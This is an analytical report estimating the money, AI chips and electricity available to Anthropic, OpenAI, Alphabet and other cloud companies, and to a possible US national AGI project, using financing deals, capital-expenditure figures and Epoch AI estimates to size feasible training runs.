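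OpenAI expects to spend roughly $750 billion on compute through 2030 and told investors that it plans to have 30 gigawatts by then, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The spending figure, OpenAI's best known, is a forecast, which is even less binding than a commitment. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, building the 28 gigawatts OpenAI still needs would cost about $1.1 trillion, so the data centres' owners would have to invest more by 2030 than OpenAI expects to pay in rent.

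### Suppliers who finance their customers

Chip makers and cloud companies have a reason to take risks that an ordinary lender would refuse, because they also earn money from the compute that the loan pays for.

The simplest arrangement is for a supplier to invest in its customer. Amazon bought $8.0 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025 (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). In April 2026 it agreed to invest another $5 billion, with an option on up to $20 billion more. In the same deal, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's compute (Axios, *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership*, 2026). Amazon would thus get at least four dollars in sales for each dollar it invests under this deal, although it also has to build and run the data centres.

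Suppliers can also guarantee loans made by others. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such deal, for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom. Investors led by funds that Apollo manages committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy the chips, lease them to Anthropic for five years, and repay the investors from the rent. The company draws the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold, and then has to cover most of what the first two groups of investors are still owed.

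| Group of investors | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The 2.75-percentage-point difference between A2 and B is worth $660 million a year on A2's $24 billion. Epoch AI treats the difference as an upper bound on the value of the guarantee, because A2 investors also get their money back before B investors do. Anthropic rents the chips, so it does not need $34.5 billion in advance. If its rent repays the whole debt in equal instalments at an average interest rate of about 6%, Anthropic pays about $8 billion a year. This does not cover the building or electricity. At the efficiency of Google's existing TPUs, a gigawatt provides about a million H100-equivalents.

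In a second set of loans, investors have lent about $15.2 billion for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the sites and supply them to Anthropic, and Google has promised to bear part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. The debt for Lake Mariner, one of the five, carries 7.75% interest, which suggests that lenders see risks that Google's promise does not remove, such as construction delays.

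Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute growth. Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue when it announced the $50 billion building programme behind these loans, and investors have lent nearly the full amount. The news site Forkast has since reported a preliminary deal for another $36 billion of chips under a similar arrangement.

There is good evidence that a developer can obtain sums of this size, but it comes from one company during a boom, and most of the chip loan depends on Broadcom's credit. Broadcom could owe up to $29 billion for one gigawatt. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028. On the same terms, the guarantees for 20 gigawatts would total $580 billion, minus whatever the developers had already repaid. If Anthropic failed, Amazon, Google and Broadcom would also all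 be hurt at once, since each would lose a major customer just as its investments lost value or its guarantees came due.

### Room to grow

A developer can buy more chips only if someone makes them or gives them up. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) argues that Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to expand their compute faster than world supply has grown because they started with a small share of it. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Perhaps 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

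Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI together had 15% to 20% of running chips. The five largest frontier developers, which also include Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and xAI, probably had less than half. Smaller AI companies used some of the rest, and other chips ran the systems that choose advertisements and social media posts. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative, especially for Google and Meta, which use their chips for many purposes.

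A developer can increase its share of compute by renting chips that already exist, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. xAI, now part of SpaceX, had built Colossus 1 for its own use, and it holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Renting them increased Anthropic's fleet by about a quarter compared with the end of 2025.

But a share cannot exceed 100%. In Epoch AI's illustration, Anthropic and OpenAI start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year, while the world total triples. Their share after t years is

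20% × (4/3)^t

It doubles in about two and a half years and exceeds 80% within five. The table starts the calculation at the end of 2025. Its last column applies the same growth rates to all five developers combined. In Epoch AI's September estimates, they had 6.1 million H100-equivalents, about 38% of the 16 million then running.

| End of | Anthropic and OpenAI | Five largest developers |
|---|---|---|
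| 2025 | 20% | 38% |
| 2026 | 27% | 51% |
| 2027 | 36% | 68% |
| 2028 | 47% | 91% |
| 2029 | 63% | over 100% |
| 2030 | 84% | over 100% |
| 2031 | over 100% | over 100% |

The two companies would use every AI chip in the world by about August 2031, and the five together by spring 2029. The slowdown would come earlier, because other users would bid up prices before giving up their last chips. Epoch AI attributes a roughly 30% rise in rental prices in early 2026 mainly to Anthropic and OpenAI.

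These dates are sensitive to how fast world supply grows. The large cloud companies' capital expenditure is growing about 70% a year, which Epoch AI thinks could mean anything from a doubling to a tripling of computing capacity. If supply only doubled each year while Anthropic and OpenAI kept quadrupling theirs, world supply would become too small to sustain their growth in spring 2028. The two companies' growth rates are also uncertain because they are based on only two or three years of data.

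Once they reached the limit, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's. To keep quadrupling it every year, the industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure each year, even allowing for better chips. Doubling annually from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, around 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, developers would still get more compute each year, but it would grow more slowly than in recent years.

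### What each company can obtain at the end of 2026

Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026, which it expects to mean about four times the computing power of a year earlier. That would give OpenAI about 7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 4.8 million, up from an estimated 1.19 million.

Anthropic's spending can be used to check its figure. In the first quarter, it spent $3 billion on a fleet of about 1.19 million H100-equivalents, or $1.15 per hour for each. That is far below the market price of an H100 because of long contracts and cheaper chips. At that price, the $5 billion of long-term compute in the third quarter would have paid for about 2 million H100-equivalents. The $5 billion of short-term compute would have added 0.5 to 1 million if it cost two to four times as much per hour. Together, these make a fleet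 of 2.5 to 3 million in August, which would reach 4 to 5 million by the end of December if it grew at a rate of 4x per year.

The table assumes a 100-day run at 40% utilisation. The usual share is 18% of the fleet, as in the OpenAI example above.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Money per year | $40 billion at the latest rate, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 | $50 billion planned for 2026 |
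| Chips (H100-equivalents) | 4 to 5 million | about 7 million |
| Largest run with half the fleet | 7 × 10²⁷ to 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Run with the usual share | about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Runs out first | chips installed in data centres with power | probably the same |

Extending the run to Epoch AI's limit of about nine months would multiply these totals by about 2.7. Either company could then use half its fleet to pass the 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP that Cotra's short-horizon anchor implies for 2026.

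Anthropic provides the clearest evidence that available compute runs out before money. It paid a premium for $5 billion of compute in a quarter when it had well over $100 billion in reserve. More money would have helped it little without a year or more of notice. The surplus of servers in late November may have reduced the notice needed. But if the surplus came from weaker demand for AI, the weaker demand would also threaten the revenue that Anthropic and OpenAI need to pay for what they have already ordered.

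## What the largest cloud companies can spend

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta are the richest private actors in AI. The first three rent computing power to other companies, while Meta builds mainly for its own products. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital expenditure forecasts they gave with their October results and gets a total of $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026.

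| Company | Guidance for 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $78.7 billion | +118% |
| Alphabet | $195 billion to $205 billion | $51.4 billion | +114% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $45.2 billion | +30% |
| Meta | $135 billion to $145 billion | $34.9 billion | +80% |
| Total | $720 billion to $740 billion | $210 billion | +84% |

The companies define capital expenditure slightly differently, so the totals are approximate. For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase, but neither gave a figure. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion together that year, which is half of the roughly $2 trillion that he calculates they had ever spent up to September 2026. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) cites a higher forecast from Melissa Otto of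 S&P Global, who expects capital expenditure on technology infrastructure to rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027.

US GDP is about $32 trillion, and the four companies plan to spend about 2.3% of that in 2026. That is a larger share than the Manhattan Project took over five years, and more than twice Cotra's ceiling for a single training run.

### Why this is not a training budget

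Much of the money pays for things other than computing equipment. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on data centres, which it expects to use for up to 40 years. If that split holds all year, about $130 billion of Alphabet's $200 billion will go on computing equipment. Amazon's total includes warehouses, robots and satellites. Only $51.1 billion of its third-quarter spending was for Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business.

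About 75% of Microsoft's capital expenditure now goes on chips and other short-lived assets, up from 50% a year earlier, according to *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. These assets start to earn money sooner than a new building does.

The companies then use most of the chips to serve customers or to run their own existing products, such as the systems that choose advertisements. Anthropic and OpenAI are among those customers, so adding their compute bills to the cloud companies' spending counts the same chips twice.

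Capital expenditure can also omit compute that a company rents. Meta will invest only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will pay rent on them from 2028 and 2029. It also rents compute from Amazon.

The companies also do not give AGI as the reason for most of the spending. Amazon and Alphabet both justified their plans by customer demand, and in Fitzgerald's latest count neither mentioned superintelligence when reporting its results. Meta is the exception. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence for everyone" in Meta (2026), but Meta has the smallest budget of the four.

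### What Alphabet could give to one project

Alphabet would be better placed than most companies to act if its board became convinced that a single project could produce an AGI. It designs its own AI chips (TPUs), owns data centres and has a leading AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

The number of chips Alphabet could use has to be inferred from its spending. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, about 12 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were sold that year, and about 30 million more should be sold in 2026. Alphabet accounts for about a fifth of the world's capital expenditure on AI, and the same share of the chips sold in 2026 would be about 6 million.

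That figure seems plausible. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter and about half as many in the second, though some were for other customers.

If Alphabet also bought a fifth of the chips in earlier years, it will have bought about 10 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Allowing for installation, 6 to 8 million of these would be running. Half of them, used for 100 days at 40% utilisation, would give

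3 to 4 × 10⁶ chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.0 to 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP

OpenAI could use half its fleet to do about as large a run in 2026 as Alphabet could. Its compute bill for the year is only a quarter of Alphabet's capital expenditure because it rents its chips. Alphabet spends about $33,000 for each H100-equivalent, including buildings. Renting the same computing power costs about $10,000 a year at the $1.15 an hour that Anthropic paid early in the year. Alphabet will still have its chips in 2027, but its larger budget gives it little advantage for a run in 2026.

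Alphabet would also have to give up revenue. At $1.15 an hour, 100 days of rent on 3 to 4 million H100-equivalents comes to between $8 billion and $11 billion. At the late-November market price of $2.95, the total is $21 billion to $28 billion. These are upper bounds, since some of the chips are already used for research and earn no rent.

Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue was $30.7 billion, according to the Korean news report *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락* (정, 2026). Even at the higher price, the run would cost Alphabet less than Google Cloud's revenue for that quarter, or at most 6% of what the whole company earns in a year. Taking chips away from search and advertising would cost much more, because Google Services, the division that includes both, brought in $96.3 billion in the quarter.

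The lasting damage could be larger than the lost rent. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet has $567.7 billion of revenue still to come from signed contracts. Customers who lost their computing power for three months would look for another supplier, and many could claim compensation. Losing a tenth of that revenue would cost Alphabet $57 billion, at least twice the lost rent. Its board would have to be very confident in the project to accept this, but the company could survive it.

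### Spending more than the business brings in

A company's free cash flow is the cash its business generates, called operating cash flow, minus its capital expenditure. When free cash flow is negative, the company has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. The combined free cash flow of the four largest cloud companies fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026.

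| Company and period | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, year to September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion |
| Alphabet, year to September 2026 | $179.5 billion | $159.8 billion | $19.7 billion |
| Alphabet, third quarter | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta, third quarter | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |

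Amazon's free cash flow was still positive in the year to March, at $1.2 billion (Amazon, 2026). It was negative in the year to September because investment rose. Operating cash flow grew 29% over that year, but net purchases of property and equipment grew by $94.8 billion (Amazon, 2026).

Microsoft still generates more cash than it invests. *Microsoft’s cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes a "widening financial divide" among the biggest spenders.

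Alphabet's free cash flow was negative in the third quarter, but it would have been close to zero without a $5.2 billion European fine and $3.2 billion put into inventory, which the company linked to sales of TPU systems. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates that Alphabet must invest $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its guidance. If operating cash flow is between the third quarter's $42 billion and the $52 billion of a year earlier, the shortfall will be $11 billion to $31 billion.

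Alphabet easily raised $41.1 billion in the third quarter, more than four times what it needed to cover the deficit. It sold $28.7 billion of bonds and other notes and $12.4 billion of new shares, and bought back none of its own stock. Meta plans to create a new class of shares to help pay for its AI work.

How long this can continue depends on how much faster investment grows than cash flow. The table starts with Alphabet's 2026 capital expenditure of $200 billion and operating cash flow of $180 billion. It assumes that operating cash flow grows 20% a year, a rate between Amazon's 29% and the 13% Alphabet achieved over the first nine months of 2026.

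| Growth in Alphabet's capital expenditure | Shortfall in 2027 | In 2028 | In 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% a year | $34 billion | $53 billion | $80 billion |
| 50% a year | $84 billion | $191 billion | $364 billion |
| 100% a year | $184 billion | $541 billion | $1,289 billion |

Since late 2025, Alphabet's quarterly capital expenditure has been about double its level a year earlier. If spending kept doubling each year, Alphabet would need more outside money in 2028 than all the largest cloud companies together are borrowing in 2026. If spending grew 25% a year instead, Alphabet could raise the outside money it needed by selling bonds at about its current pace.

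### What investors feared in the autumn

In late November, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. Reuters reports in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, or about two fifths of the four companies' capital expenditure. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which it said made trouble in one part more likely to spread.

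Alphabet's accounts contain examples of what the Bank meant. The company has given $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar promises for other companies' data centres and power equipment. Its signed contracts include $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture that Google partly owns. Alphabet also holds stakes in Anthropic and SpaceX, both of which lost value in the third quarter.

Share prices had already fallen before the warning. Alphabet lost almost 13%, or $500 billion of market value, on 29 October, the day after its results. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) calls it the worst trading day in the company's history. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (The Next Web, 2026). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to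 darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) reports that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and possible political limits on data centres. An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

These falls do not show that investors had turned against AI spending itself. Meta reported negative free cash flow and raised the low end of its spending guidance, but its shares rose more than 5% because its revenue beat expectations. Alphabet's revenue and earnings both fell short of expectations. Growth in its search revenue had slowed from 19% to 12% in two quarters, and some investors suspect that AI is taking business from search, which pays for much of Alphabet's investment in AI.

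The $500 billion loss was 13% of Alphabet's value, so the company was still worth about $3.3 trillion. If it could borrow 10% to 50% of that, as Cotra guessed, it would get $330 billion to $1.7 trillion. The upper end would pay for the imaginary Alpha's trillion-dollar project. No company has tested whether lenders would agree to lend that much, and Alphabet's $41 billion in one quarter is far below even the lower end.

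### Whether revenue can keep pace

The companies answer these worries by saying they can't build fast enough to satisfy their customers. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply". D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon is installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or more than 2 million a year. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said customers were taking up the capacity almost as fast as it arrived.

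Executives who are asking investors for money have every reason to say this. Their sales figures are better evidence.

| Cloud business | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| AWS (Amazon) | $46.0 billion | 39% |
| Azure (Microsoft) | $33.2 billion | 48% |
| Google Cloud (Alphabet) | $30.7 billion | 103% |

Together these businesses grew by about 56%, while the three companies' capital expenditure grew by 85%. Some gap is normal, because a data centre earns nothing until it opens. But Amazon projects that AWS will grow only slightly faster in 2027 and 2028, at just over 40% a year, even though its capital expenditure on AWS has doubled. Jassy insists that "we can fund this plan", and Amazon probably can, but under the plan investment would run well ahead of sales for some time.

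Alphabet's figures are more encouraging. If its servers last six years and its buildings twenty, $200 billion of capital expenditure adds about $25 billion a year in depreciation. Google Cloud's annualized revenue is already $62 billion higher than it was a year ago, which is enough to cover that depreciation and leave something for electricity and staff. The six-year assumption has some recent support, since the rent for an H100 rose during 2026, four years after its release, although Cottier and colleagues' estimate of how fast hardware loses value would imply a shorter life. However, part of Google Cloud's growth came from selling TPU systems outright, which brings in revenue only once per system.

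If spending keeps doubling every year, capital markets will probably stop the growth before AGI. Cash flow is growing far too slowly to support doubling, and borrowing on the scale in the table for 2028 would strain even Alphabet. Revenue is more likely to keep pace if spending grows by 25% to 50% a year. With hardware improving 1.35-fold a year, the computing power these companies buy would still grow 1.7- to 2-fold annually, compared with about 2.5-fold for the world market since 2024.

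Cloud revenue in 2027 should be the best guide to which view is right, because the data centres the companies paid for in 2026 will be open by then. If AWS grows by more than 40% as promised, and operating cash flow starts to rise faster than capital expenditure, the companies will be able to pay for most of their expansion themselves. If growth slows while new servers go unrented, the demand of 2026 will look temporary. The surplus The Information described in late November could be an early sign of this, or just a result of many deliveries arriving at once.

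The reasons companies give for changing their plans will also help show whether hardware or financing limits their spending. Microsoft cut its 2026 guidance by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and more cuts of that kind would point to a hardware shortage. Cuts after a failed share sale, or after a sharp rise in the interest that bond buyers demand, would suggest that financing is the limit. Another quarter of negative free cash flow would be little evidence either way, because it is expected under both views.

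Alphabet can already reach the compute that Cotra's short-horizon anchor implies for 2026. Her medium-horizon anchor implies more compute than any bond market could finance. Financing determines whether the companies can obtain enough compute when the requirement is somewhat above what they can reach now and a few more years of rapid growth would meet it.

### What Alphabet can obtain at the end of 2026

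| | Alphabet |
|---|---|
| Money per year | $195 billion to $205 billion of capital expenditure, about $130 billion of it for servers and networking |
| Chips (H100-equivalents) | about 6 million bought in 2026, with 6 to 8 million running at the end of the year |
| Largest run with half the fleet, 100 days | 1.0 × 10²⁸ to 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| The same run over nine months | 2.8 × 10²⁸ to 3.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
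| Runs out first | chips installed in data centres with power |

Alphabet could raise more money than it could quickly turn into compute. If it put all its operating cash flow into the project and kept selling bonds and shares at the third quarter's rate, it would have about $340 billion a year, slightly more than Cotra's ceiling. At $33,000 each, that would pay for about 10 million H100-equivalents, a third of what the world is buying in 2026. Alphabet would have to outbid other buyers for the extra 4 million and find buildings and electricity for them.

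Alphabet has already secured some of its future supply. At the end of September, it had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for later years, covering chips, servers, electricity and video rights. It also had $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that had not yet started. These contracts give Alphabet a claim on hardware that a newcomer would have to wait for, and it could later decide to use much of that hardware for a single project. However, Alphabet must keep paying even if the revenue does not arrive.

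## A United States national project

Alphabet would have to outbid other buyers to expand its fleet of AI chips faster. The US government could instead try to make American companies pool the chips they already own in a single project. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation.

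In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how large a training run such a project could carry out by the end of 2027. They assumed that the government starts the project, that it uses private companies' chips, and that spending on compute reaches the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project or Apollo took at its peak. They also assumed political support, so they present their result as an estimate of what is physically possible rather than a prediction.

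### From Apollo's budget to a training run

At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP in a year, which was about $122 billion at the size of the economy in 2025. NASA's spending during Apollo peaked at 0.8%, or $244 billion. (Cotra's percentages for the two projects were higher because she added up several years.) Berg and Ho supposed that the government would spend at the Apollo level for three years and then use all the chips for 100 days:

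0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The factor of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the money for things other than hardware. The bracket adds up the three years, with each year's dollar buying 1.3 times as much speed as the last. An H100 provides 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar of its price, and 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds. The 0.4 is utilisation, and the final 2 is there because an H100 is twice as fast when training in the 8-bit format.

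On these figures, the government would own about 17 million H100-equivalents after three years. Including buildings and other costs, each would cost about $57,000 in the first year and $34,000 in the third.

Berg and Ho then reached a similar result without counting any public money. They valued the AI hardware already in the United States at $99 billion, using Nvidia's sales and writing off each chip over four years. If Nvidia's sales continued on trend, American buyers would add about $230 billion of hardware a year, almost the same as the Apollo budget. The existing and new hardware would total about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

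They estimate that 100 days on those chips would provide about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The utilisation and number format from their first calculation give 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, closer to their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹. The headline figure would be 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and about 400 times that used for Grok 4. It includes a doubling from 8-bit training, which the runs calculated above for OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet do not, so the figure comparable with those runs is about 10²⁹ FLOP.

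### New money or existing chips

A project that took the same share of GDP as Apollo would spend about $256 billion in 2026. That is a little over a third of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest this year, and about a quarter of what Fitzgerald expects them to invest in 2027. A national project would have roughly matched private spending when Berg and Ho wrote, but it would now be much smaller.

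The companies have also acquired chips earlier than Berg and Ho expected the project to. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If chip makers have sold about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, some 32 to 40 million of them should be running, depending on how long installation takes. If the five companies' share is still 71%, they would have 23 to 28 million, the number Berg and Ho expected the project to have at the end of 2027.

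| | Berg and Ho, by the end of 2027 | Updated, at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo-level budget per year | $244 billion | $256 billion |
| Cost per H100-equivalent, with buildings | $57,000, falling to $34,000 | about $33,000 |
| Chips from one year's budget | 4 to 7 million, rising over the three years | 8 million, at current prices |
| Chips from pooling | 27 million | 23 to 28 million |
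| 100 days on the pooled chips, 8-bit | 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 1.6 to 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The five companies' pooled chips amount to three times what a year of Apollo-level spending could buy. This estimate could be too high, because some of the chips are abroad, where a host government might object. It could also be too low, because it leaves out chips owned by SpaceX and smaller American cloud companies.

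The government could rent the pooled chips instead of buying them. Renting 25 million H100-equivalents for 100 days would cost $69 billion at the $1.15 an hour that Anthropic paid early in the year, or $177 billion at the late-November market price. Either sum fits within one year of spending at the Apollo level. The owners would want more than the going rate, since they would be breaking contracts with their customers, but the main difficulty would be getting them to agree at all.

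### The price a very large buyer pays

Berg and Ho acknowledged that they ignored how the project's own demand would affect prices. As a simple example, suppose the world spends $1 trillion on AI hardware and buildings in a year and gets 30 million H100-equivalents, and that factories can't make any more at short notice. If the US government adds $256 billion and nobody else cuts spending, the price rises by 26%. The government gets about 6 million chips instead of the 8 million it expected, and everyone else gets 6 million fewer than before.

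The world's total compute does not change in this example. Public money moves chips from companies to the state, and chip makers and their suppliers receive the higher price. Over several years the spending would increase the total, because high prices and guaranteed orders give manufacturers a reason to build factories. A government that wanted more compute in 2029 might therefore do better to pay for factories in 2027 than to bid for chips.

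### Fabrication, packaging and memory

AI chips are made in several stages, each of which can limit supply. A foundry, usually the Taiwanese company TSMC, prints the processors on discs of silicon called wafers. Advanced packaging then joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data fast enough to keep it busy.

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then, and that electricity would be the first limit on growth, followed by chips. The tightest stages of chip production were packaging and memory. TSMC was more than doubling its packaging capacity during 2024 and planned to add 60% a year until 2026, but new plants need specially trained staff and complex equipment from many suppliers. Memory makers had sold nearly all their high-bandwidth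 memory until 2026, and much of their growth came from converting production of ordinary memory.

Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips to grow by 30% to 100% a year. The computing power sold has since grown about 2.5-fold a year. If better designs account for a factor of 1.35, the number of chips has grown by about 85% a year, close to the top of Epoch's range. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, projected that the world's stock would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027. This implies about 51 million at the end of 2026, almost exactly the estimate used here. Packaging and memory production have evidently expanded quickly, though they may still limit growth.

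Wafer supply could also become a constraint. In 2024, Epoch AI calculated that making 2 million H100s would use only 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometre capacity. At the same rate, the 30 million H100-equivalents of 2026 would use 75%. The true share is lower because newer chips provide more compute per wafer and TSMC has added capacity, but AI chip production can no longer expand without taking substantial capacity from phones and other products. Epoch AI thought that devoting all of TSMC's most advanced production to AI until 2030 would increase available compute about tenfold. The US government could offer to pay for this but has no power to order TSMC, a Taiwanese company, to do it.

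### How much electricity the project needs

Berg and Ho estimated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, about the capacity of the world's largest nuclear plant. They started from a server with eight H100s, which draws 10,200 watts, and added 10% for cooling and other overheads. They assumed that hardware becomes 40% more efficient each year and multiplied the result by the 40% utilisation rate.

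That last step is hard to defend, because a chip waiting for data still draws a lot of power. Real fleets provide a check. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 supported 1.74 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the world total at just over 15 million H100-equivalents and just over 10 gigawatts.

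| Basis | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent | Gigawatts for 27 million |
|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho | 0.27 | 7.4 |
| Berg and Ho, without the 40% | 0.69 | 18.5 |
| World stock, January 2026 | 0.67 | 18 |
| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | 1.09 | 29 |

The project would therefore need about 18 to 29 gigawatts, or 2.5 to 4 times the published figure. The lower end is more likely if most of the chips are new.

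A demand of 18 to 29 gigawatts weakens the case for putting everything in one place. Berg and Ho thought that the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants planned for 2027 could supply the project, and that expanding the site at Abilene, Texas, to 7.4 gigawatts would take only about 2% of the state's generating capacity. The larger demand would take 9% to 17% of that capacity, and the planned gas plants would cover less than half of it. Cost is a smaller problem, since the larger supply would cost $20 billion to $31 billion at Berg and Ho's price of about $8 billion for 7.4 gigawatts.

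A project that pools existing chips could leave them in their current data centres, which already have power. The data centres could work on one model together if they exchanged results quickly enough. Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop linking the main American data centres. Each exchange would take at least 0.11 seconds, which allows up to 240 million updates to the model in 300 days, enough for runs far above 10²⁹ FLOP. The amount of data sent in each exchange is a tighter constraint. One 2024 network switch at each site would limit a run to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Larger runs would need more switches and fibre, which Epoch AI thought would be cheap compared with the chips.

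Power limits the use of new chips. Epoch AI reported in 2024 that transformers took up to two years to arrive, grid connections about five years and transmission lines about ten. Gas plants were expected to be faster, at under two years to build, but Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that waiting times for large gas turbines have since reached six years and that manufacturers have sold their output through 2027. Epoch AI was more optimistic in *What will AI look like in 2030?*, and judged that power was unlikely to hold back training before 2028 because developers could use solar panels with batteries or off-grid gas generators.

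### Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster

The best-known forecast of a national project is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He projected that the largest training clusters would keep growing tenfold every two years.

| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions of dollars | 1 gigawatt |
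| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts |

The projection in the first row was close. Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents. Aschenbrenner also thought that AI investment could reach about $1 trillion a year by 2027, and in 2026 it has nearly reached that level.

His cost for 2030 implies $10,000 per H100-equivalent. Alphabet's $33,000 would fall to about that if hardware improved 1.35-fold a year for four years. His power figure looks too high because it assumes that each H100-equivalent will still need a kilowatt. If efficiency keeps improving 1.28-fold a year, as Epoch AI found for 2010 to 2024, new chips in 2030 would need about a third as much power for the same compute, and the cluster would need 30 to 40 gigawatts. Berg and Ho thought a data centre of the size he expected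 for 2028 could train a model about ten times larger than he estimated.

Aschenbrenner expected electricity to be a tighter limit than investment, a view that Dubach says later became the industry's consensus. He also expected the government to take over AGI research within a few years, once its leaders recognised what was at stake, but this has not happened so far.

### Powers over chips and electricity

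The most useful law for a national project is probably the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows the president to make companies put national security orders ahead of commercial ones. The Manhattan Project relied on a similar priority rating, and Berg and Ho note that the government invoked the Act more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticizes presidents of both parties for stretching the meaning of national defence and turning the Act into a general tool of economic intervention. A president who wanted to apply it to AI would have many precedents.

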